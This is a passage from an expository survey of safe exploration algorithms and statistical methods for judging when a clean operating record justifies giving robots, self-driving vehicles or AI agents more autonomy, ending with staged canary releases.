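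*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) next adapted SafeOpt to robotics, using it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. This version doesn't use the Lipschitz constant *L*, so the engineer no longer has to guess it. The algorithm admits a setting when the setting's own lower confidence bound is above the threshold, as Sui and colleagues had also suggested. Safety now depends entirely on the confidence intervals, and the experiments set *β* to 2 instead of using the theorem's formula. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, reports that others have applied algorithms of this family to a particle accelerator and to deep brain stimulation.

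### Getting there and getting back

An engineer can turn a dial straight from any safe setting to any other. A rover has to drive across the ground in between, and it may roll into a crater that it can't climb out of. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this kind of problem. A Markov decision process is a set of states, with the actions available in each state and a rule for where each action leads. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the trusted set only if it passes three tests:

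- the measurements and the Lipschitz constant imply that the state is safe;
- the agent can reach it from the current trusted set;
- the agent can get back to that set by a route on which every state also passes the safety test.

Shielding, described in the previous section, also keeps an agent away from dead ends, but it requires a model of the dangers in advance, whereas SafeMDP learns where they are as it explores. SafeMDP still requires a model of where each action leads, and the original version assumes that every action has exactly one outcome.

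Turchetta and colleagues tested the method with a simulated rover on a height map of Mars made from satellite images. The map covered an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and may drive 20 metres before it hears from Earth again. They set the simulated rover's limit at 25 degrees, so it could climb at most 0.47 metres from one square to the next. It started on a plain between a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out.

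SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement without attempting an unsafe move. When the researchers removed the test for getting back, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A version that kept both tests but ignored expanders was safe, though it covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

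However, the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the rover. The researchers tuned the kernel to get both safety and reasonable progress, and they fixed *β* at 2 because the theorem's value would have made the rover too cautious. They describe this as aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole trip. If each round were safe with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance of completing 525 rounds without an accident would be about 0.5%.

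Real rovers also skid, so Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow an action to have several possible outcomes. A state now counts as safe only if the agent is certain to be able to reach it and get back without passing through a dangerous state, wherever it skids. They extended the method to robots that push unfamiliar objects, as a household robot might in a pantry, and demonstrated it on a real robot arm. Their model assumes that the robot knows the probability of each outcome of each action, though it doesn't know in advance which places are dangerous. On an unfamiliar surface, an engineer may not know how likely the robot is to skid.

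### Growing the region in which a controller is stable

In the Simplex architecture, engineers work out the recovery region in advance, and a simple controller takes over before the machine leaves it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) shows how a machine can start with a small region of this kind and enlarge it with data.

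The example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Any controller has a region of attraction, the set of states from which it will bring the rod back to upright without the rod leaving that set. The standard tool for finding this region is a Lyapunov function *v*, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every state with *v* ≤ *c* leads to a next state with a smaller *v*, then *v* keeps falling, as the ball's height does when it rolls downhill, and all those states belong to the region of attraction.

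The algorithm has to check this without knowing exactly how the rod will move, so it uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state and assumes the worst outcome within the confidence interval. As a simplified example, let *v* be the square of the distance from upright:

- At a distance of 2, *v* is 4. The model predicts a next distance of 1.5, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 1.8, where *v* is 3.24, so the state passes.
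- At a distance of 3, *v* is 9. The model predicts 2.6, give or take 0.5. The worst case is 3.1, where *v* is 9.61, so the state fails.

The algorithm then gathers more data at states that have already passed. Suppose this narrows the second prediction to 2.6, give or take 0.2. The worst case becomes 2.8, where *v* is 7.84, so the state at 3 now passes. If all the states between 2 and 3 also pass, the region grows to 3. A computer can test only a grid of states, so the real condition requires *v* to drop by an extra amount, based on a Lipschitz constant, to cover the gaps between grid points.

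As the region grows, the algorithm also improves the controller by choosing, at each stage, the one with the largest region it can certify. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimated region always lies inside the true one. In their experiments, the method improved a neural network controller on a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. The starting core is a controller that works close to upright, which engineers can usually design from ordinary physics. The theorem also assumes that the intervals contain the true motion as often as they should.

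### The intervals that engineers actually use

SafeOpt's theorem sets *β* by the formula

*β* = 2*B* + 300 *γ* ln³(*t*/*δ*),

where *t* counts the trials and *γ* measures how much they could reveal about the function. At the tenth trial, with *δ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 1, the second term alone is about 99,000. Its square root is about 314, so the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations to either side of the best guess. With intervals like that the gate would hardly ever admit anything.

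Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a simple constant instead, usually 2, 3 or 4, so none of them had the guarantee that SafeOpt is known for. To test whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions, drew 10,000 sets of noisy data from each and checked whether intervals of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, 27% of the data sets produced an interval that missed part of the function, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

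An interval can be wrong at a point the algorithm never visits, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They repeated this with a newer formula that gives much narrower intervals than the original but preserves the guarantee. The newer formula also requires the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a measure of the function's size. The *B* in the formula above is a limit on the square of this norm. The norm is larger for functions that bend more sharply than expected from the kernel. All the test functions had a norm of 10.

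| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
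| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance shows where the chosen setting's result lies between the safety threshold (0%) and the best possible result (100%).

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was completely safe, so the guarantee held when its conditions were met. When the norm was too low, about one run in seven was unsafe on the worst function in the test, although the overall rate of unsafe runs was still under the promised 1%. The worst function matters because the theorem covers each function separately, and an engineer's only robot may behave like that one.

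Nobody knows how to work out the norm for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. An engineer may know that a motor's response is smooth, but has no method for concluding from this that the norm is at most 10, for example. Engineers can't test several values either, because the first trial already has to be safe. A very large guess would be safe, but it often prevents the algorithm from starting.

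### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

The last row of the table is the replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose which setting to try next, but the process no longer has any say over what is safe. After a trial at *x* with the measured result *y*, LoSBO admits *x*′ if

*y* − *E* − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

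where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true result at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and the result at *x*′ can be lower than that by at most *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′). If *E* and *L* are correct, LoSBO is certain to be safe, and engineers can adjust *β* as they like to make the search faster.

Noise can push a measurement below *h* even when the setting is safe, and in a factory that might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling *E* to avoid such false alarms. They have no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, although it did well in their tests.

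LoSBO would still have made the mistake with the dial. If the trial at 0.5 measures 0.4 and *E* is 0.1, the lower bound is 0.3, and with *L* = 1 the algorithm admits 0.8. The zeros in the table don't contradict this, because the researchers calculated *L* from the test functions and added 10%, which no engineer can do with an unknown machine. A shorter account, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests taking *L* from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Engineers can at least discuss a value chosen this way, because "The result can't drop by more than 3 when I turn the dial by 1" is a claim about the machine that a colleague can dispute.

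### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that engineers usually don't know the Lipschitz constant or the largest measurement error either. They prefer to keep SafeOpt and estimate the norm during the run. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method with a safety theorem.

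After each trial, a computer generates 1,000 random functions that all fit the measurements so far. It sorts them by norm and takes a value near the top of the list as its estimate of the real function's norm. If the real function is like another random draw from the same source, its norm is unlikely to exceed that estimate. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can vary less and the estimate becomes tighter.

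In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in only two cases. The researchers also used the algorithm to tune two numbers in the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that balances on the end of a rotating arm. The controller's performance improved considerably over 30 trials, and none of them was unsafe.

The theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the settings used in these experiments, it guarantees a safe run with a probability of about 89% (0.9 × 0.99), and only with 99% confidence. It also assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues discuss this as the method's main limitation, since nobody can sample from the process that produced the real machine. A pendulum whose response has a sudden jerk, of a kind that almost never appears in the random functions, could have a norm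 far above the estimate. The engineer therefore has to guess what sort of function the machine follows instead of guessing a number. That may well be easier, but the 200 test cases can't settle whether it is, because the researchers generated those functions themselves.

### Gaps and many dimensions

SafeOpt can't cross from one safe region to another if the ground between them is unsafe. *GoSafe* (2021) extends it to search for the best setting anywhere. The robot may try an uncertified setting, and a backup controller takes over if the robot comes too close to a state from which it might not recover. This is the same fallback as in the Simplex architecture, and it works only if the backup controller can interrupt a bad trial before it does harm. The controller has time to stop a robot arm that begins to swing too widely, but not a painful electric pulse, which is over too quickly.

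Adding adjustable settings causes two problems. The first is computing time, because SafeOpt checks every point on a grid. With 50 values for each setting, two settings give 2,500 points and eight give about 39 trillion. Fiedler and colleagues say that algorithms of this type become impractical with more than about three settings. They avoid the grid by using LoSBO's trusted set, which is a collection of balls, one around each trial, with radius (*y* − *E* − *h*)/*L*. A computer can search inside each ball without a grid. Tokmak and colleagues instead draw small cubes around the trials and give each cube its own fine grid. In simulation they improved walking robots with six and eight settings, although the algorithm only had to find a small correction to a controller that another method had already trained.

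The second problem is a shortage of evidence, which faster computers don't solve. Suppose one trial can show that a tenth of each setting's range is safe. Covering every combination then takes ten trials with one setting, a hundred with two, and a hundred million with eight. With many settings, an algorithm can still find a good combination near the seed, but the trusted set will be a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

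### Asking somebody who knows

All the methods so far learn by trying things, so they need a safe starting point and a way to measure how close each trial came to the limit. An office trainee instead learns by asking a more experienced colleague whenever something unfamiliar comes up. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when asking for help is enough to prevent disaster.

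In the model, the agent faces a sequence of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor to show what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The agent aims to maximize the product of these probabilities, because a single catastrophe cannot be undone. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

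Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero. Most theory about learning from experience has a weaker goal, that the average loss per step should approach zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million steps meets this weaker goal, since its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. But if any of those mistakes could be fatal, a falling error rate doesn't make the learner safe.

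They replace the Lipschitz constant for results with an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, the same action is almost as safe in a similar situation, and the loss is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. The agent doesn't need to know *L*. Once the office manager has approved a €300 bill from a regular supplier, the assistant can approve one for €310, but it should ask about a bill from a stranger.

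The first theorem shows that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of situations can do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. If the mentor's decisions follow no pattern that the agent can learn, the agent must ask about every new region of situations, and skipping one may be fatal.

The second theorem shows that an algorithm can make both the extra risk and the share of questions approach zero over time, if the mentor's decisions come from a class of rules that the agent knows and that is simple enough. "Simple enough" can mean that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Suppose the manager approves every bill below a certain amount but hasn't said what the amount is. If amounts can be any fraction of a cent, an opponent can keep choosing bills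 closer to the limit and force mistakes forever, so this class doesn't meet the condition. But it does meet the theorem's other condition, which requires a finite VC dimension (a less demanding kind of simplicity) and situations that come from a spread-out distribution instead of an opponent's exact choice.

This moves the initial trust from a safe setting to a person. The agent ends up nearly as safe as its mentor but no safer, so it inherits the mentor's blind spots. The mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, and the model assumes the mentor will answer any number of questions, guaranteeing only that they will become rarer. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), proves that under similar assumptions an agent can also do its job well in settings where some actions cannot be undone. Its bound on the agent's losses grows exponentially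 with the number of dimensions, so here too the guarantee is of little use in complicated settings unless the agent has a very long time to learn.

### How far apart are two emails?

Every method in this section needs a way to measure the distance between two actions. For a robot this is easy, because a dial setting of 1.3 is 0.1 away from 1.2. But language-model agents write emails, edit files and run commands, and there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two such actions are.

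Counting the characters that differ doesn't work, because "Pay €1,200" and "Pay €12,000" are nearly identical as text. Embeddings, lists of numbers that software computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, have the same problem. Sending a contract to the right client and sending it to a competitor would get similar embeddings, even though the second would be a disaster.

If the distance measure places safe and unsafe actions close together, the Lipschitz constant *L* has to be large, and the trusted set would hardly grow even though the mathematics is correct. Suppose two emails are 0.01 apart, and the first has a safety score of 0.5 while the second has −0.5. Then *L* must be at least 100. With a safety threshold of zero, a lower bound of 0.5 on the first email's score admits only actions within 0.005 of it.

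Plaut and colleagues require only that there be some way to represent situations in which similar situations call for similar actions. The agent doesn't need a full description of that representation. This seems plausible for some office work. A company could compare invoices by amount, account age and how often it has paid the supplier before, and similar invoices would mostly deserve the same treatment. Such a representation is much harder to imagine for an agent that can run any command on a computer, where a one-character mistake can delete the wrong folder.

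Office work also lacks the measurement that SafeOpt depends on. When the dial at 0.5 gives a result of 0.4, the engineer learns that the setting was safe and how far the result was from the safety limit. A payment is usually either right or wrong, and 300 correct payments don't show whether the assistant came close to a mistake on any of them. The company can still count failures, but it has to judge how many successes in a row are enough.

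## Deciding how long a clean record must be

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds, and staff check the first 1,000 and find no mistakes. Estimating its failure rate as 0 divided by 1,000 is too optimistic, because an agent that gets one refund in 2,000 wrong would have the same clean record about 61% of the time.

### The zero-failure bound

The company can instead work out how bad the agent could be and still have a fair chance of producing this record. Let *p* be the probability that any one refund is wrong, and assume for now that the refunds are independent, so that a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual practice is to find the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

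(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If one of the *n* refunds was wrong, the company has to add the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives about 4.74/*n*.

| Refunds checked | Upper bound on *p*, no failures | Upper bound on *p*, one failure |
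|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% (1 in 34) | 4.66% (1 in 21) |
| 1,000 | 0.30% (1 in 334) | 0.47% (1 in 211) |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% (1 in 33,400) | 0.0047% (1 in 21,100) |

The office manager who wanted 200 clean drafts before letting the assistant send mail was accepting a failure rate of up to 1.5%. At 40 messages a day, that would allow three bad messages in a working week. Any approval rule based on a number of cases, like those Utah has set for an AI system that renews prescriptions, implies an accepted failure rate in the same way.

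After one wrong refund in 1,000, the agent needs nearly 600 more correct ones to bring the bound back to 0.3%. The company must keep the failure in the count, because if it restarts from zero after each mistake, even a poor agent will eventually pass. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, but about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

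The 5% is the chance that an agent with a failure rate of *p* would get this far by luck. This doesn't mean the company's agent has a 95% chance of being better than *p*. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that these two kinds of confidence have very different meanings. The chance that the agent is better than *p* also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the first refund.

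### Failure rates too low to test

A bound of 3/*n* is useful for refunds, but some systems have to be far more reliable. In civil aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could get around this. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs also need too much testing. Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But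 that figure holds only if the failures are independent, and confirming this by observing joint failures would take as much testing as before.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system can be much worse than its target and still pass every test that is practical to run.

Self-driving cars made the problem widely known. In 2013, US road accidents killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) restates the figure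 as 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance faster, but only by carrying the public before that evidence exists.

Western aviation authorities accept evidence of careful development instead of statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion target, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both careful development and independent checks, including statistical testing. It can do so because each protection system is one of several layers, so it has a less extreme target.

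### How fast exposure may grow

The company with 1,000 clean refunds may care less about the exact failure rate than about what happens if it lets the agent issue 1,000 more. To calculate this, it needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what it believed about *p* before seeing any refunds. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

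With a uniform prior, the chance that the next refund is correct after *n* correct ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To find the chance that the next *m* are all correct, the company multiplies:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* and *m* both 1,000, this is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly 50%. Doubling the agent's total exposure therefore brings a nearly 50% chance of a failure, however long the clean record already is. To keep the risk at 5%, the company could allow only 52 more refunds. At about 5% growth per step, going from 1,000 refunds to a million would take some 135 steps, and the chance of completing them all without a failure would be 0.1%.

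Small steps limit how many more refunds go out before somebody finds the first failure and stops the agent, but they don't improve those overall odds.

### How a belief in perfection changes the odds

A uniform prior gives very good agents almost no weight. It assigns a probability of only one in a million to a failure rate below one in a million. A company may have good reason to be more hopeful, for example if a short, well-tested script checks every refund against the original purchase before releasing the money.

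Suppose it believes there is a 1% chance that the agent never makes a mistake, and spreads the other 99% uniformly over all possible error rates. After 1,000 clean refunds, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is more than 95%, compared with 50% under a purely uniform prior. A perfect agent would certainly produce this record, while the imperfect agents in this prior had, on average, about a one in a thousand chance of doing so. The record therefore raises the probability that the agent is perfect from 1% to 91%.

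This result is suspiciously strong for a starting belief of only 1%. It depends on assigning most of the other 99% to agents so bad that they would have failed within a few refunds. A real agent that has passed the vendor's tests is more likely to fail once in a few thousand refunds, and 1,000 clean refunds do little to rule out that failure rate.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as "I am 82% sure that this system has no dangerous faults". The method then uses the prior that leads to the worst conclusion among all those that fit these beliefs.

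If the company wants to double the agent's 1,000 refunds, the worst case is an imperfect agent that fails about once in 1,340 refunds. A much worse agent would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next 1,000. The calculation for a company that starts out 82% sure of perfection goes like this:

- The imperfect agent has a 47.5% chance of getting through the first 1,000 refunds. The 18% doubt therefore shrinks to 0.18 × 0.475, or about 0.086, against 0.82 for the perfect agent.
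- The chance that the agent is imperfect is now 0.086 / (0.82 + 0.086), or about 9.4%.
- An imperfect agent has a 52.5% chance of failing during the next 1,000, so the overall risk is 0.094 × 0.525, or about 5%.

To justify the same 95% confidence that a 1% hunch seemed to provide, the company needs to be 82% sure beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's calculation. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, rather than RAND's 275 million, to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million. A uniform prior gives RAND's figure to within one mile, so the classical calculation is not especially conservative.

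A fatality changes these results far more than it changes the rule of three. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor's confidence came mostly from the belief that the vehicle was extraordinarily safe, and such a vehicle would hardly ever have had a fatal accident.

Even a small doubt matters a great deal at the start. Strigini (2025) imagines an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of an accident is one in 10 million per mission, but who thinks it might otherwise be one in 100. The overall chance is then

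0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

which is ten thousand times the figure that the assessor thinks is probably right. Clean missions reduce it quickly, because a system that fails once in 100 missions soon gives itself away.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this reasoning into a policy for growing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which they call confidence bootstrapping. An operator starts with a small fleet and uses each stretch of clean operation to justify a larger one:

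1. The operator chooses how sure it must be that the next period will pass without a mishap, for example 95%.
2. It estimates, from design reviews and tests, the probability that the vehicle has no dangerous faults.
3. These two numbers determine a multiplier, *k*. After an amount *T* of clean operation, the operator may allow *k* × *T* more.
4. As clean operation accumulates, *T* grows and so does the allowance. A single mishap ends the process.

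The table gives the prior belief in a fault-free system that each multiplier requires.

| Further operation allowed (*k*) | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the record | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Half the record | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equal to the record | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times the record | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times the record | 86% | 93% | 99% |
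| 100 times the record | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, where the next step is a hundred times larger, the required prior belief is practically the same as the confidence the operator wants to end up with. Bishop and colleagues write that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and here the clean record adds almost nothing.

In their example for ordinary road vehicles, the decision maker is 80% sure that the accident rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each stage of testing. The multiplier is 3. One test vehicle drives for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 clean vehicle-months, the operator may allow 39 more, or about 4.3 months for a fleet of nine.

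A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. With *k* = 5 and a constant fleet, one clean year justifies five more. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one clean year justifies only √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, more years. In another example, five industrial vehicles run for two years, and then the factory starts to add ten a month. The record then covers as little as the next ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the record always covers at least about the next 15 months.

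The policy makes most sense for machines with a simple task and a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. Nobody can seriously claim an 80% chance that a car in city traffic, or a language model, has no faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore allow a weaker belief, that the failure rate is below some very small number. This works about as well as a belief in perfection until exposure becomes large. Suppose the company is fairly sure that its refund agent fails at most once in 100,000 refunds. Over 2,000 refunds, this adds at most 2% to the risk, which the company can almost ignore. Over 100,000 refunds, an agent that fails at exactly that rate has a 63% chance of at least one failure, so the company can no longer expect a clean record even if its belief was right.

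The mathematics also holds only if the vehicle stays the same and its future trips come from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the trips in the record. A single test car can't sample every region where the full fleet will drive, so this condition is hardest to meet in the first few stages.

### When the agent or its surroundings change

Software companies change their products all the time. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that, strictly speaking, any change to a self-driving car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that repeating full road tests before every update would probably be unaffordable. It proposes deploying when there is a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety, then using operating data to strengthen that expectation, provided the company has a strong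 safety culture.

How much of the old record still counts depends on how sure the company is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues take a vehicle with 69 million clean miles, just enough to claim that it is as safe as a human driver, and ask how far its successor must drive before the company can make the same claim about it.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
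|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the first version needed from scratch because the assessor started with a stronger belief about the first version, being 90% sure that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver. In this calculation, the assessor's only prior belief about the second version is that it is probably no worse than the first. An assessor with independent grounds for trusting the new version could use those instead.

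The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) works through a similar case, in which a vehicle has driven in one city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 during the summer.

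In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Added to 200 clean summer scenarios, they raise the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Further winter driving would add little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The method doesn't yet cover changes to the vehicle's software.

The belief that new conditions are no worse can also be completely wrong. The guidance software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had a good record on Ariane 4, whose sideways speed never grew large enough to trigger the fault. A thousand more successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed it. Bishop and colleagues put the probability that the first Ariane 5 control system would destroy the rocket at 100%. The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the guidance unit on Ariane 5's flight path, and that such a test would have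 exposed the fault. The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it helped them restart an interrupted countdown.

For the same reason, a company should check what kinds of cases make up its total. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, models reliability separately for each kind of situation. If only 5 of the 1,000 clean refunds were in a foreign currency, the zero-failure bound for foreign refunds alone is 45%. A company deciding whether to let the agent handle a new foreign market should start from that bound, not the 0.3% for refunds in general.

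### Records with missing detail

Operating records may also leave out how an agent failed. A refund agent can fail by paying a claim it should refuse or by refusing one it should pay, and a log may record either mistake only as "failure". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a similar case, a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

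While the record is clean, the missing detail makes no difference, since there are no failures to classify. After the first failure, it can matter a great deal. In their calculation, the monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion decisions without a failure. An assessor who distinguishes the two types of failure may then need about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who treats them as the same.

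Under weaker assumptions, no number of clean decisions is enough. If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor might never miss a danger, then once the monitor misses one, the worst-case conclusion is that it is not a good monitor, and no clean record can reverse that. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong can't draw this conclusion and ends up too optimistic, even with a method designed to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for each possible type of failure and using the worst one.

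### Correlated, undetected and expensive mistakes

The rule of three works only if refunds are independent, but agents often face runs of similar cases. Suppose the 1,000 refunds came from 20 faulty products, with 50 nearly identical claims for each. An agent that handles the first claim for a kettle correctly will probably handle the other 49 correctly too. The record is then closer to 20 observations than to 1,000, and the upper bound on the chance of mishandling the next product is 14%.

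Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, more clean tests can lower the assessor's confidence. In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% sure that a protection system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then begins to fall. A very long clean run could come from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one if the tests were too easy or nobody was noticing the failures. After enough tests, a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none at all, because they are evidence that one success does not practically guarantee the next.

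Confidence doesn't fall this way if the system may have no faults, though it can still level off below certainty. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who begins 70% sure that there are no faults, and who thinks there is a 10% chance that successes come in runs, can never become more than about 87.5% sure, however many clean tests they watch.

A company can estimate what share of failures its reviewers catch by slipping some refunds it knows to be wrong into the review queue and counting how many they notice. If they notice only 30%, the true failure rate could be more than three times the calculated bound, so 1,000 apparently clean refunds support a bound of 1% instead of 0.3%. The company should also wait before adding a decision to the record. If customers usually take up to two months to complain about an unfair refusal, last week's decisions can't be counted as clean yet.

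Finally, a count of clean refunds doesn't measure how much a failure would cost. With a bound of 0.3%, the next 1,000 refunds could be expected to include up to three wrong ones. If the agent can pay at most €50 at a time, those mistakes would cost no more than €150. If the company raises the limit to €5,000, they could cost €15,000, even though the agent's record is the same. To keep the expected loss at €150, the company would need a record a hundred times as long, or 100,000 clean refunds. Those refunds would also have to include large ones, since an agent may handle a €5,000 claim differently from a €50 one, and some may do so because the stakes are higher.

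## Releasing a system in stages with gates between them

The refund company could have its own staff check the agent's first 1,000 decisions. But for many systems, the cases that matter come up only once the public uses them, so the developer has to build a track record with real customers while limiting how many of them a mistake can reach. Before a staged release, the developer decides what to measure and sets a gate, which is the result required to continue. It lets in a small group, waits long enough for harm to show, and lets in a larger group only if the results meet the gate. It also keeps a way to return to the previous stage.

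### Canary releases

Software companies call a small first stage a canary release, after the birds that coal miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. Suppose an online shop handles a million orders a day, and its current software loses 0.1% of them. The shop sends 1% of orders, chosen at random, through a new version. If the new version works as well as the old one, it should lose about 10 of its 10,000 orders on the first day. If it loses 0.3%, about 30 orders will fail, 20 more than usual. Switching every customer to the new version at once would have lost about 2,000 extra orders that day.

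The shop might set the gate at fewer than 20 failures in the first 10,000 orders. A new version as good as the old one would then fail the gate by chance about once in 300 attempts, and the version that loses 0.3% would pass about once in 45. The gate can't detect a small deterioration. A version that loses 0.12% of orders would lose about 12 orders instead of 10, and the shop would need a few hundred thousand orders to notice the difference.

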